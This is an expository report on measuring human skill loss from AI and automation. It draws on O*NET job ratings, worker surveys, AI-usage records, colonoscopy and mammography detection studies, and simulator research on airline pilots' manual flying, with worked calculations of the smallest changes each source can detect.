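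5. O*NET publishes the new ratings, usually in August.

A fall of half a point is about the smallest that the ratings could reliably show. Burgoyne and Reeder report a median standard error of 0.13 points for the average of the eight analysts' ratings, so:

**standard error of the change = √(0.13² + 0.13²) = 0.18 points**

**smallest detectable change = 2.8 × 0.18 = 0.5 points**

This standard error reflects only how much the analysts disagree with one another. If O*NET has covered an occupation before, the analysts can see its earlier average ratings, and Burgoyne and Reeder give this as a likely reason the analysts agree so closely. Seeing the old ratings could also keep the new ones close to them, so the analysts could agree with one another and still miss a real change.

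The slow updates also shrink any measured change in the average across occupations. The August 2026 release has new ability and skill ratings for 157 occupations. If AI had lowered the required level of some skill by a full point in every occupation, and the analysts had recorded that drop in all 157, the database average for all 912 would have fallen by only 0.17 points (157 ÷ 912).

Even an up-to-date rating could differ from what workers can do. Experienced tax preparers might remain good at arithmetic for years after their job stopped requiring it. More worryingly, the job might still require good arithmetic, because somebody has to catch AI's mistakes, while the people doing it gradually lose the skill through lack of practice. The rating would then stay at 4.0, and O*NET would not show the decline.

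### O*NET's response to AI

O*NET has begun using AI to produce some of its data. In December 2025 it published new ratings of work styles, such as dependability, for 891 occupations, produced by combining AI with expert judgment. It has also proposed expanding its description of working conditions from 57 items to 81, including electronic monitoring and digital collaboration, partly to prepare for collecting more data with AI.

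These changes make the database more current but harder to use for measuring trends. In February 2026, for example, O*NET replaced its five levels of job preparation with four and reassigned 325 occupations, so an occupation's level could change even if the work did not. Fewer employers and workers are also responding to O*NET's surveys, and it has sought larger samples and made more use of occupational experts to compensate. If experts describe a job differently from the people doing it, ratings could shift for that reason alone.

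In June 2026 the Labor Department asked for public comments on modernizing O*NET, including how to make it more timely (Federal Register, 2026). Job advertisements are a faster source of data, since employers post new ones every day.

Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, are wary of job advertisements, which they compare to marketing. They recommend that O*NET consider adding 16 measures of AI's impact, most of which would estimate whether AI could do a task or job by itself or help a person do it. Several language models would produce the ratings, so O*NET could update them without a survey as AI improved. Because no workers would be surveyed, the ratings would show what AI can do but not how much workers still practice their skills.

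### What workers report about their own jobs

Some surveys come closer to measuring practice because individual workers report what they do. Three of them include questions about problem solving and discretion, which is the freedom to decide how to do one's work. Workers with little discretion have fewer chances to exercise judgment.

| Survey | Last comparable round before ChatGPT | Latest round | Relevant questions |
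|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and Employment Survey (Britain) | 2017 | 2024 | Influence over tasks, methods, effort and quality; importance of activities such as solving problems |
| European Working Conditions Survey | 2015 | 2024 | Complex tasks; solving unforeseen problems; choice of methods, order and speed |
| Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) | 2011–18 | 2022–23, mostly before AI spread | How often people read, write, calculate and solve problems at work; choice of methods and order |

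In Britain, workers' discretion over how they do their jobs fell sharply during the 1990s and was still well below its 1992 level in 2024. Generative AI can't have caused a decline that began three decades before it spread. Skill requirements rose for much of this time, and jobs requiring a degree became much more common between 1986 and 2012. The qualifications jobs require can therefore rise while workers' discretion falls.

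The European survey found little change before AI. In 2015 about four in five workers in the European Union said their job involved solving unforeseen problems on their own, and about three in five said it involved complex tasks. Both shares had changed by only a few percentage points since 2005. The survey interviewed people by telephone in 2021 because of the pandemic and returned to in-person interviews in 2024, so the 2024 results are more comparable with those from 2015. The shift to working from home between 2015 and 2024 may have changed how much discretion workers have.

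The questions about work that accompany the PIAAC test have a better baseline, from 2022–23. They ask how often people face problems at work that take at least 30 minutes to solve. If AI let people solve many of those problems in five minutes, they should report facing them less often in the next round. This would be fairly direct evidence of lost practice, but as with the test, the wait for new results from the same countries is long.

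The surveys can detect only moderately large changes. The 2017 British survey interviewed about 3,300 workers. If half of them said they had a lot of discretion, the standard error of that share would be about 0.9 percentage points. The smallest detectable change between two rounds of that size would then be 3.4 points, or somewhat more in practice. Changes in a single occupation would be much harder to detect, because few occupations have more than a few dozen people in the sample.

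Answers can also mislead because how complex a task seems depends partly on how good someone is at it. An accountant who has forgotten how to reconcile accounts without software may find the job more complex than before, so a loss of skill could raise the share of people who report complex tasks. Someone who solves problems by asking a chatbot may still say the job involves solving problems. Questions about how often people do a specific task without AI would be less ambiguous than questions about complexity.

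### Using records of AI conversations to measure exposure

AI companies have detailed records of what people ask their chatbots to do. The best-known analysis of such records is the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by O*NET's list of about 20,000 tasks. Microsoft researchers have done something similar with Copilot. These records measure exposure to AI, not skill, but they don't depend on people's memories, and companies can publish results within months.

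The main alternative is to ask experts which tasks AI could do. Putka and colleagues point out that people who know a job well often know little about AI, and vice versa. Expert estimates also cover only what AI could do, while records of conversations with AI show what people use it for.

In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers used the index to estimate how jobs would change if people stopped doing the tasks that Claude covers. They found that these tasks require an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for the economy as a whole, so removing them would generally leave less demanding work. Travel agents, for example, would stop planning complicated trips but still sell tickets. Some jobs would become more demanding, such as that of property managers, who would stop bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts. Anthropic calls the overall effect deskilling, in the older sense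 that jobs would require less skill. The estimate does not measure whether travel agents who stopped planning trips would eventually become worse at it.

A simplified version of the calculation, with invented figures for tax preparers, shows how much depends on what people do with the time they save:

| Task | Share of working time | Years of education required |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing clients | 40% | 12 |
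| Calculating tax | 40% | 14 |
| Checking complicated returns | 20% | 16 |

The average before AI is 13.6 years. If AI takes over the calculations and the other two tasks keep their relative shares of working time, the average falls slightly:

**(0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 16) ÷ 0.6 = 13.3 years**

But if tax preparers spend all the time they save on checking complicated returns, it rises:

**0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 16 = 14.4 years**

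The same use of AI can therefore make a job either less or more demanding. An estimate based only on the remaining tasks leaves out any harder work that people take on instead. It also assumes that years of education are a good measure of a task's difficulty, and that AI takes over the other tasks completely, when people may still need to check the results.

Putka and colleagues criticize this kind of research more broadly. They argue that chatbot records cover only a narrow part of how people can use AI at work, and that studies that add up the effects on separate tasks miss the connections between tasks and work that task lists rarely include, such as helping colleagues. They suspect that such studies have overstated how much of people's jobs AI can do. These objections are a good reason not to treat the Anthropic estimate as a forecast, but they matter less for comparing AI use across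 occupations.

Even for that purpose, the records are limited because a conversation about a task does not show what the user does for a living. A student who asks Claude for help with a tax problem could make tax preparers look more exposed than they are. Observed exposure, a measure Anthropic introduced in March 2026, partly addresses this by focusing on professional use. According to Cottrill Research's *New Measures for Examining AI’s Impact on Labor Markets*, it shows which tasks people are actually automating at work, out of those that language models could speed up. The emphasis on automation is useful because people in the trials tended to learn less when AI did the work for them than when it explained things. But the measure is still an average for each occupation, so it can't distinguish a tax preparer who hands everything to AI from a colleague who never uses it.

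O*NET's delays also affect measures of exposure. Of the 19 main studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed, 16 used its data, so researchers often match current AI use to job descriptions that are several years old. Updating the descriptions would create a different problem. If O*NET dropped calculating tax from its list because AI had taken it over, a measure based on the new list could show tax preparers as less exposed to AI, even though they had stopped practicing the skill. Researchers who want to compare test scores in more and less exposed occupations should therefore keep using a task list from before late 2022, even after O*NET replaces it.

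## Detection rates in colonoscopy and breast screening

Job ratings and worker surveys describe what people do, but not how well they do it. Medical records come closer to measuring performance, because many hospitals count how often each doctor finds what a test is meant to detect. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for cancer and adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

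AI software can now analyze the video during a colonoscopy and mark possible growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) measures assisted performance when the software is on and doctors' unaided performance when it is off.

### Why hospitals track the ADR

Hospitals most want to prevent cancers that appear after a colonoscopy has found none, but these are rare and can take years to emerge. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is available much sooner. *Nationally automated colonoscopy performance feedback*, a trial in UK hospitals, notes that these later cancers are more common among patients whose doctors find few polyps, the wider class of growths that includes adenomas. Each additional percentage point of ADR is associated with a 3% lower risk of later cancer, according to a trial registration on the website Syfrah. US doctors now have a target ADR of 35%, according to *Artificial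 Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025).

The ADR is an imperfect measure of skill. It counts patients instead of adenomas, so a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three gets the same score as a doctor who finds all four. It also depends on who the patients are, since older people and men have more adenomas.

### The Polish study

The main evidence that AI can make experienced doctors worse at working without it comes from four clinics in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. The clinics introduced AI between November 25 and December 14, 2021, as part of a randomized trial. From then on, each day was randomly assigned to be with or without AI, and the software switched on or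 off automatically.

The doctors therefore continued to do many colonoscopies without AI. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after AI was introduced, to give doctors time to get used to it. Before AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterward, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms hardly changed the result.

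The doctors may have been missing mainly less dangerous growths. They found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. But the confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of three per 100 to a rise of three, so the results are also compatible with a fall of nearly half.

### Other explanations for the fall

Both the use of AI and the mix of patients changed that winter. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues point out that having more men should have raised the ADR. The younger age should have lowered it, but probably only slightly. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, a difference of 20.8 points. For age alone to lower the ADR by 6 points, the older group's share of patients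 would have had to fall by 29 percentage points (6 ÷ 0.208), far more than a three-year drop in the median suggests.

Differences that the clinics did not record are a bigger concern. For more than a third of patients, the researchers did not know the reason for the colonoscopy. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains after the adjustments.

The clinics also did many more of these procedures in the later period, 1,382 including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that tiredness or lack of time could have lowered the ADR. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in procedures mainly to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which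 let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. If these patients replaced people who would have come for screening, the doctors' total workload grew less than the number of these procedures. But patients from the waiting list may also have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

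Choosing AI days at random makes days with and without AI comparable after December 2021, but it does not make either comparable with the months before, so these problems remain. Zhou also questions whether all the later patients without AI were part of the randomization.

The results on days when doctors used AI suggest that something besides skill may have changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, no better than the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In another trial, the same software raised the ADR by about a fifth, and a similar gain here would have produced a rate of about 34% (28.4 × 1.2). Busier clinics, or patients with fewer adenomas, would lower detection both with and without AI. A loss of skill could do so too, since doctors using AI still do much of the searching themselves. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may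 have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because regular exposure to it had made the doctors worse when they worked without it.

The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the ADR dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The clinics with the highest rates before AI also had the largest falls, and the researchers say these clinics may have returned to their usual level after an unusually good period. That could explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others, but it explains the overall fall less well, because the researchers did not choose the clinics for having done well in those months.

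In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the fall appeared at several clinics and among most of the doctors, which "points to a genuine change in behavior." They were more cautious in a later reply to critics, describing the study as a source of hypotheses and calling for rigorous trials to follow it. The reply appeared with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

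Even a real change in behavior might not be deskilling. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they were using AI. The ADR can't show whether doctors have stopped searching carefully or have forgotten how to search. In the first case they might recover within days of losing the software for good, while in the second they would need retraining.

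### Studies that found no fall

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it entirely. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

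*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single center in Japan for three years. Half of the rooms had AI, so doctors worked both with and without it. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Unaided detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
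| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On non-AI days, in the first three months | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After AI was gone | 28.3% before, 27.2% after (not significant) |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After AI was gone | 31.9% before, 36.3% after (not significant) |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |

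The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is precise enough to make a lasting fall of 6 points unlikely. A simple calculation from the raw numbers gives a fall of 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 2.7. However, these doctors had not found more polyps while using AI, so they may not have relied on it much. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, and doctors could have become worse at finding those.

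Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right if AI lowers doctors' unaided detection only while they still use it at other times. That explanation doesn't fit the Japanese results well, because those doctors also moved between rooms with and without AI.

Growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill in Japan, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and among the less experienced Norwegian doctors. The Norwegian group did its second set of colonoscopies without AI an average of 17 months after its first. The second set included only 476 colonoscopies, so the trial could reliably detect only a change of about 8 percentage points or more in the group's detection rate.

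The Japanese patients examined with and without AI also differed, even though the researchers had matched them. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) argues that these cancers were too large for AI to have made much difference, so the two groups probably differed in unmeasured ways. The reply concludes that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy vary too much in length, patients and methods to settle the question. A recent review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, also calls the evidence inconsistent.

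A crossover trial would give a clearer answer. Each doctor would work for some periods with AI and others without it, in random order, so that growing experience and seasonal changes affected both conditions equally. Budzyń and colleagues recommend such trials. So does Omer Ahmad of University College London, in a commentary described in The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*.

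### How many colonoscopies it takes to detect a fall

The rule that the smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors also works for detection rates. If doctors do *n* colonoscopies in each period and the ADR falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, then:

**standard error of the change = √[(0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ n]**

For 2.8 standard errors to equal 6 percentage points, *n* must be about 820. The Polish study was slightly smaller, so the smallest fall it could reliably detect was about 6.4 points.

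A doctor who does 200 colonoscopies a year would need about four years of data from before AI and four years from after it, with every later procedure done unaided. Comparing one year with the next could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 12 points. In the Polish study, the average doctor did 42 unaided colonoscopies before AI and 34 afterward. With so few procedures, a single doctor's adenoma detection rate would have had to fall from 28% to about 6% for the change to be reliably detectable, so the study can't show which doctors got worse.

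Registries, which collect results from many hospitals, have far more data. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) does about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. If only 5% of them were done without AI, those 12,000 procedures would be enough to detect a fall of about 2 percentage points in the detection rate between one year and another. The smallest detectable fall would actually be somewhat larger, because colonoscopies by the same doctor are not independent.

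Counting later cancers instead would take far longer. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports a study in which 0.21% of patients who had a colonoscopy in the years before AI developed cancer 6 to 36 months later. If each percentage point lost from the adenoma detection rate raised that risk by about 3%, a 6-point fall would raise it to about 0.25%. Detecting the increase would require about 200,000 colonoscopies in each period and waiting up to three years.

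In the same study, the rate of later cancers fell to 0.11% after AI was introduced. The drop is encouraging for patients, but it doesn't show how well their doctors would have done alone, and other improvements in care could have contributed. The study's records also showed adenomas in only 1.8% of patients before AI and 3.6% afterward, far below the rates in Poland or at the VA. The records probably missed most adenomas, so a large database is not enough if hospitals don't record findings reliably.

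### Do registries record whether AI was on?

Detection statistics often don't record whether doctors used AI, which makes it impossible to separate unaided skill from assisted performance. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, the VA gave AI to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. But GI & Hepatology News reports that the VA had no data on whether doctors used AI in each procedure.

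An increase like this could conceal a loss of skill. Suppose that doctors at the facilities with AI used it in 80% of procedures and had an ADR of 57.4% with it. If their unaided ADR had fallen by 6 points, from 50.7% to 44.7%, the overall rate would be:

**0.8 × 57.4% + 0.2 × 44.7% = 54.9%**

This matches the reported rate, although the figures for each type of procedure are invented. The VA has since decided to buy AI for all its facilities, so it will no longer have a comparison group without the software.

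The trial by Pedersen and colleagues used data from Norway's registry, Gastronet. They say the registry collects information on bowel preparation, sedation and the reason for the procedure, among other things, but they don't mention whether it records the use of AI. They knew which colonoscopies involved AI because their trial had separate phases.

AI use can be recorded in colonoscopy data. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* analyzes 12,214 colonoscopies with AI and 5,390 without. Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, grouped doctors at an Australian hospital by how often they used it. Registries that recorded both whether AI was used in each procedure and how often each doctor used it could compare the unaided results of frequent and occasional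 users. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately.

Such an audit could still mislead if doctors chose when to use AI. They might switch it off for patients who seemed unlikely to have adenomas, which would lower their unaided ADR without any loss of skill. Choosing the AI days at random, as in Poland, avoids this problem. If doctors left AI on all the time, hospitals would need to plan some unaided procedures to audit.

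The detection rate for sessile serrated lesions might provide some evidence of declining skill even when doctors use AI. These flat growths can also become cancer, but the usual ADR excludes them. AI did not improve their detection in the VA study. If that holds generally, finding them still depends mostly on the doctor's own searching, and a fall in their detection rate could be an early sign of less careful work. But they are hard to find and often go unrecorded. Doctors reported them in only about 0.6% of the colonoscopies in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics*, so a modest decline would be detectable only in a large registry.

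### Breast screening

Most evidence from breast screening is about radiologists working with AI. In a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women (Gommers et al., The Lancet, January 2026), radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI. The remaining cancers, called interval cancers, were found between screenings. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

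These figures measure radiologists' performance with AI, not their unaided skill. The group screened without AI could be more informative. If the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, its results show how well they worked unaided while also using AI for other women. Researchers could check whether detection in that group declined during the trial. But at about seven cancers per 1,000 women, the group would have had only about 370 cancers, so comparing the first half of the trial with the second could reliably reveal only a change in detection of about 13 percentage points or more.

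Routine audits have the same difficulty because breast cancer is much rarer than adenomas. Detecting a fall from 74% to 68% in the share of cancers found would take about 890 cancers, from roughly 130,000 women, in each period. A radiologist who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year would see about 35 cancers a year and would need about 25 years to see 890. A national program could screen enough women within a year, but it would then have to wait two or three years for the interval cancers to appear.

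Many European programs have two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If the programs recorded each radiologist's opinion before showing the AI's, they could compare those opinions with the women's later diagnoses. But an opinion given by a radiologist who expects AI help may not reflect how well they could read the mammogram without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that people search mammograms less effectively when they expect AI support.

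Test sets would give faster results. In the UK, people who read screening mammograms take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which tests them on sets of difficult cases whose diagnoses are already known. A set contains many more cancers than the same number of ordinary mammograms, and everyone reads the same cases, so differences between patients can't explain differences in scores. If participants read the cases without AI, and the organizers knew which clinics used AI in daily work, the organizers could compare how scores changed at clinics with and without it. But people may search more carefully when they know they are being tested, so PERFORMS would be better at detecting lost skill than the lapses of attention that may explain the Polish results.

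## Manual flying skill in airline pilots

Aviation has watched for skill loss from automation for longer than any other profession. Its automation is mostly autopilots and flight computers, not modern AI, so pilots' experience is a better guide to detecting skill loss than to predicting the size of AI's effects. The autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle adjusts engine power, and the flight management computer stores the route and steers the autopilot along it. When pilots fly by hand, the flight director can show them which way to move the controls. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reports in *Flightpath Management* (2022) that pilots fly by hand for only a small part of their time in the air, usually during takeoff and landing.

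Airline accident rates showed no sign of a decline in manual flying skill. They continued to fall in 2013, although rates rose for air taxis and several other kinds of business flying, according to the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator. In the same year, a working group of US officials, industry experts and researchers concluded that gaps in pilots' knowledge and skills had led to more errors in manual flying, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. Accidents can become rarer while manual flying gets worse because the accident rate measures how safely pilots fly with automation. Automation makes almost every flight safer, and unaided skill matters most on the few flights when the automation fails or the pilots have to take over suddenly.

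### Why accidents are too rare to reveal a loss of skill

Even if a loss of skill did raise the accident rate, it would take a huge number of flights to show it. Suppose that airlines have *A* accidents in one period and 20% more in a later period with the same number of flights. For rare, independent events, the standard error of a count is about the square root of the count, so:

**standard error of the change = √(A + 1.2A) = √(2.2A)**

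For a rise of 0.2*A* to equal 2.8 standard errors:

**A = 2.8² × 2.2 ÷ 0.2² = about 430 accidents**

If one flight in a million ends in an accident, that means 430 million flights in each period.

Near misses are more common than accidents, but still too rare to be a useful measure. 50SkyShades' *Hazardous Airliner Landings Are Rare, Data Show, but Pilot Reporting Lags* describes data from the equipment maker Honeywell on more than 20 million flights over 15 years. On just over 200 of them, the approach to landing set off the last warning the cockpit gives before a collision. At that rate, about one in 100,000, detecting a 20% rise would take 43 million flights in each of the two periods being compared, about twice as many as Honeywell analyzed. Pilots' own reports would be even less useful, because pilots did not report most of these warnings.

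An increase in accidents caused by poor manual flying is even harder to detect in the total, which also includes accidents with other causes. If poor manual flying causes a tenth of accidents and those accidents double, the total rises by only 10%. Detecting that rise would take about 1,650 accidents in each period (2.8² × 2.1 ÷ 0.1²). That many accidents would take many years to occur, and safer aircraft could easily lower the accident rate by more than 10% in that time.

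### What accident investigators noticed

Investigators reconstruct individual flights, so they can notice poor flying even when there are too few accidents to show a trend. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands Airport in England in fairly good weather. The pilots decided to fly the approach by hand but forgot a setting, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. When they noticed they were slightly too high, they switched the flight director off. They had enough distance to recover, but the pilot at the controls could not hold a steady path and let the speed fall too low. The aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators found no fault in the aircraft and concluded that inadequate manual flying skill had contributed significantly to the accident.

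Other accidents involved lapses of judgment and attention as well as poor control. In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway in San Francisco after the crew misunderstood the automation and didn't notice their speed dropping. The inspector general's audit also cites a 1994 review of major accidents involving flight crews, which found that pilots made errors in monitoring the aircraft or each other in 31 of 37 cases.

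These investigations gave regulators specific weaknesses to look for. But investigators mostly study flights that went wrong, so they can't tell how many other pilots have the same weaknesses, or whether earlier generations flew better.

### Tests in flight simulators

Researchers can measure pilots' unaided skill by switching off the automation in a simulator, as Gillen (2010) did in *Diminishing Skills?* with 30 airline pilots flying five basic maneuvers. On a five-point scale, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs, all below the license standard of 4, according to the inspector general's audit. Yet 80% of the pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, so what pilots say about their practice may be a poor guide to their skill. The study had no earlier scores for comparison, so it doesn't show whether their skill had declined.

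Ebbatson looked for a link between manual flying skill and practice. In a Boeing 737 simulator, 66 pilots flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. Low cloud then forced them to abandon the landing and climb away. Examiners rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but notably weaker than the rest.

Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month kept a steadier speed. The correlation between the number of these approaches and variation in speed was −0.44 after adjusting for total flying hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots on this measure. Total flying hours did not predict performance. Ebbatson calculated 74 measures of each pilot's flying, and recent practice had a statistically significant link with 12 of them, compared with about four expected by chance.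 But pilots often choose whether to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may do so more often.

Comparing pilots by work schedule is fairer, because long-haul pilots make far fewer landings whether or not they like flying by hand. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers from a European airline. The airline chose nearly all of them at random and scheduled the test as part of their work, so the sample did not consist of confident volunteers. Seven captains strayed beyond the limits allowed in a licensing test, compared with two first officers. A gap that size could arise by chance about 7% of the time. The captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was also more than twice as large as the first officers', and chance is a much less likely explanation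 for that difference.

The captains were also 20 years older on average, and their latest simulator training had focused on decisions instead of manual flying. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, partly separated practice from age and rank by comparing four groups, 126 pilots in all. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the details:

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Landings in past 30 days |
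|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 3.5 |

Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul was the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of rank, total experience and time since flight school. Age does not seem to have been the main cause of weaker flying, because the short-haul captains did no worse than the long-haul first officers, who were seven years younger.

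The two groups still differed in aircraft. The long-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul pilots' A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but they are not identical. Long-haul pilots would make few landings even without an autopilot. The comparison is therefore good evidence that lack of practice weakens manual flying, but it does not show how much of the weakness is due to automation. With 69 short-haul and 57 long-haul pilots, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more.

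### Hand control lasts longer than navigation

Pilots flying by hand must also work out where they are, remember what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested these skills separately in 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours.

The pilots' manual control skills were mostly intact. While approaching the airport area without the autopilot or flight director, they missed 13 of 144 assigned courses, speeds and altitudes, compared with 5 of 144 on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant, even though only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced flying this way.

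Navigation was much worse. Without the flight management computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and climb away with no significant errors. Seven were at least two nautical miles off in judging where to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

The researchers also made instruments fail without the usual automatic alerts. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 kept following the readings until a warning indicated that the aircraft was about to stall, or lose lift. Half the pilots set off this warning at least four times.

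Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure a decline directly. But their results match those of a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to a set standard and retested them after four months without flying. Those pilots could still control the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and awareness of their position had deteriorated significantly. A test that measured only how smoothly pilots fly would therefore miss the skills that seem to fade fastest.

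Watching the automation may not be enough to keep those skills. During the 747 tests, the researchers asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. These pilots may have lost the habit of following the aircraft's progress, or they may always have found it hard to concentrate.

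### What routine simulator checks miss

Airline pilots regularly return to the simulator for training and checks. The pilots tested by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues did so four times a year. These sessions could provide a frequent measure of unaided skill for the whole profession, but they have three weaknesses.

A pass-or-fail result hides most differences in skill between pilots. All of Ebbatson's participants had just passed an official proficiency check, including the 22% whom examiners then rated as notably weaker. If the average pilot became somewhat worse but stayed above the minimum, the pass rate would not change.

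The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. Pilots may also fly by hand only briefly. One pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the inspector general's auditors that most pilots turn on the autopilot "as soon as they can" to avoid making mistakes.

A numerical score on an unannounced, hand-flown exercise would be far more informative. As in the randomized trials, about 390 pilots in each of two years would be enough to detect a fall of 0.2 standard deviations. The same exercise would have to be new to both groups, which is hard to ensure because pilots talk to one another.

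### What regulators did

In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. That November it issued a rule requiring more training in manual flying, including departures, arrivals and recovery from stalls. The 2009 crash of a regional airliner near Buffalo, New York, partly prompted the rule, according to PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp*. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

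The inspector general's January 2016 audit found that the FAA knew little about how much pilots practiced manual flying. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. Auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines and found that only two analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and none of the nine specified how long pilots should practice it in their initial simulator training. The FAA had not checked whether its 2013 advice had led to more manual flying.

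Its non-binding 2022 guidance goes further, recommending that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The simulator studies show that recent practice matters but don't establish how much is enough. Europe's aviation safety agency updated its advice in June 2025 to recommend that pilots assess the risks before flying by hand, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025).

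Pilots may soon get even less practice. In October 2026, the FAA proposed conditions for what would be the first automated takeoff system on a commercial passenger jet (Daleo 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*).

### Why flight recorders do not yet fill the gap

Airlines routinely collect data from flight recorders, but they don't yet have a standard measure of how well pilots fly by hand. The recorders store hundreds or thousands of measurements, and software flags deviations from the expected values, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) explains. This catches dangerous flying whether or not the autopilot is on, but it can miss poor technique that stays within the limits.

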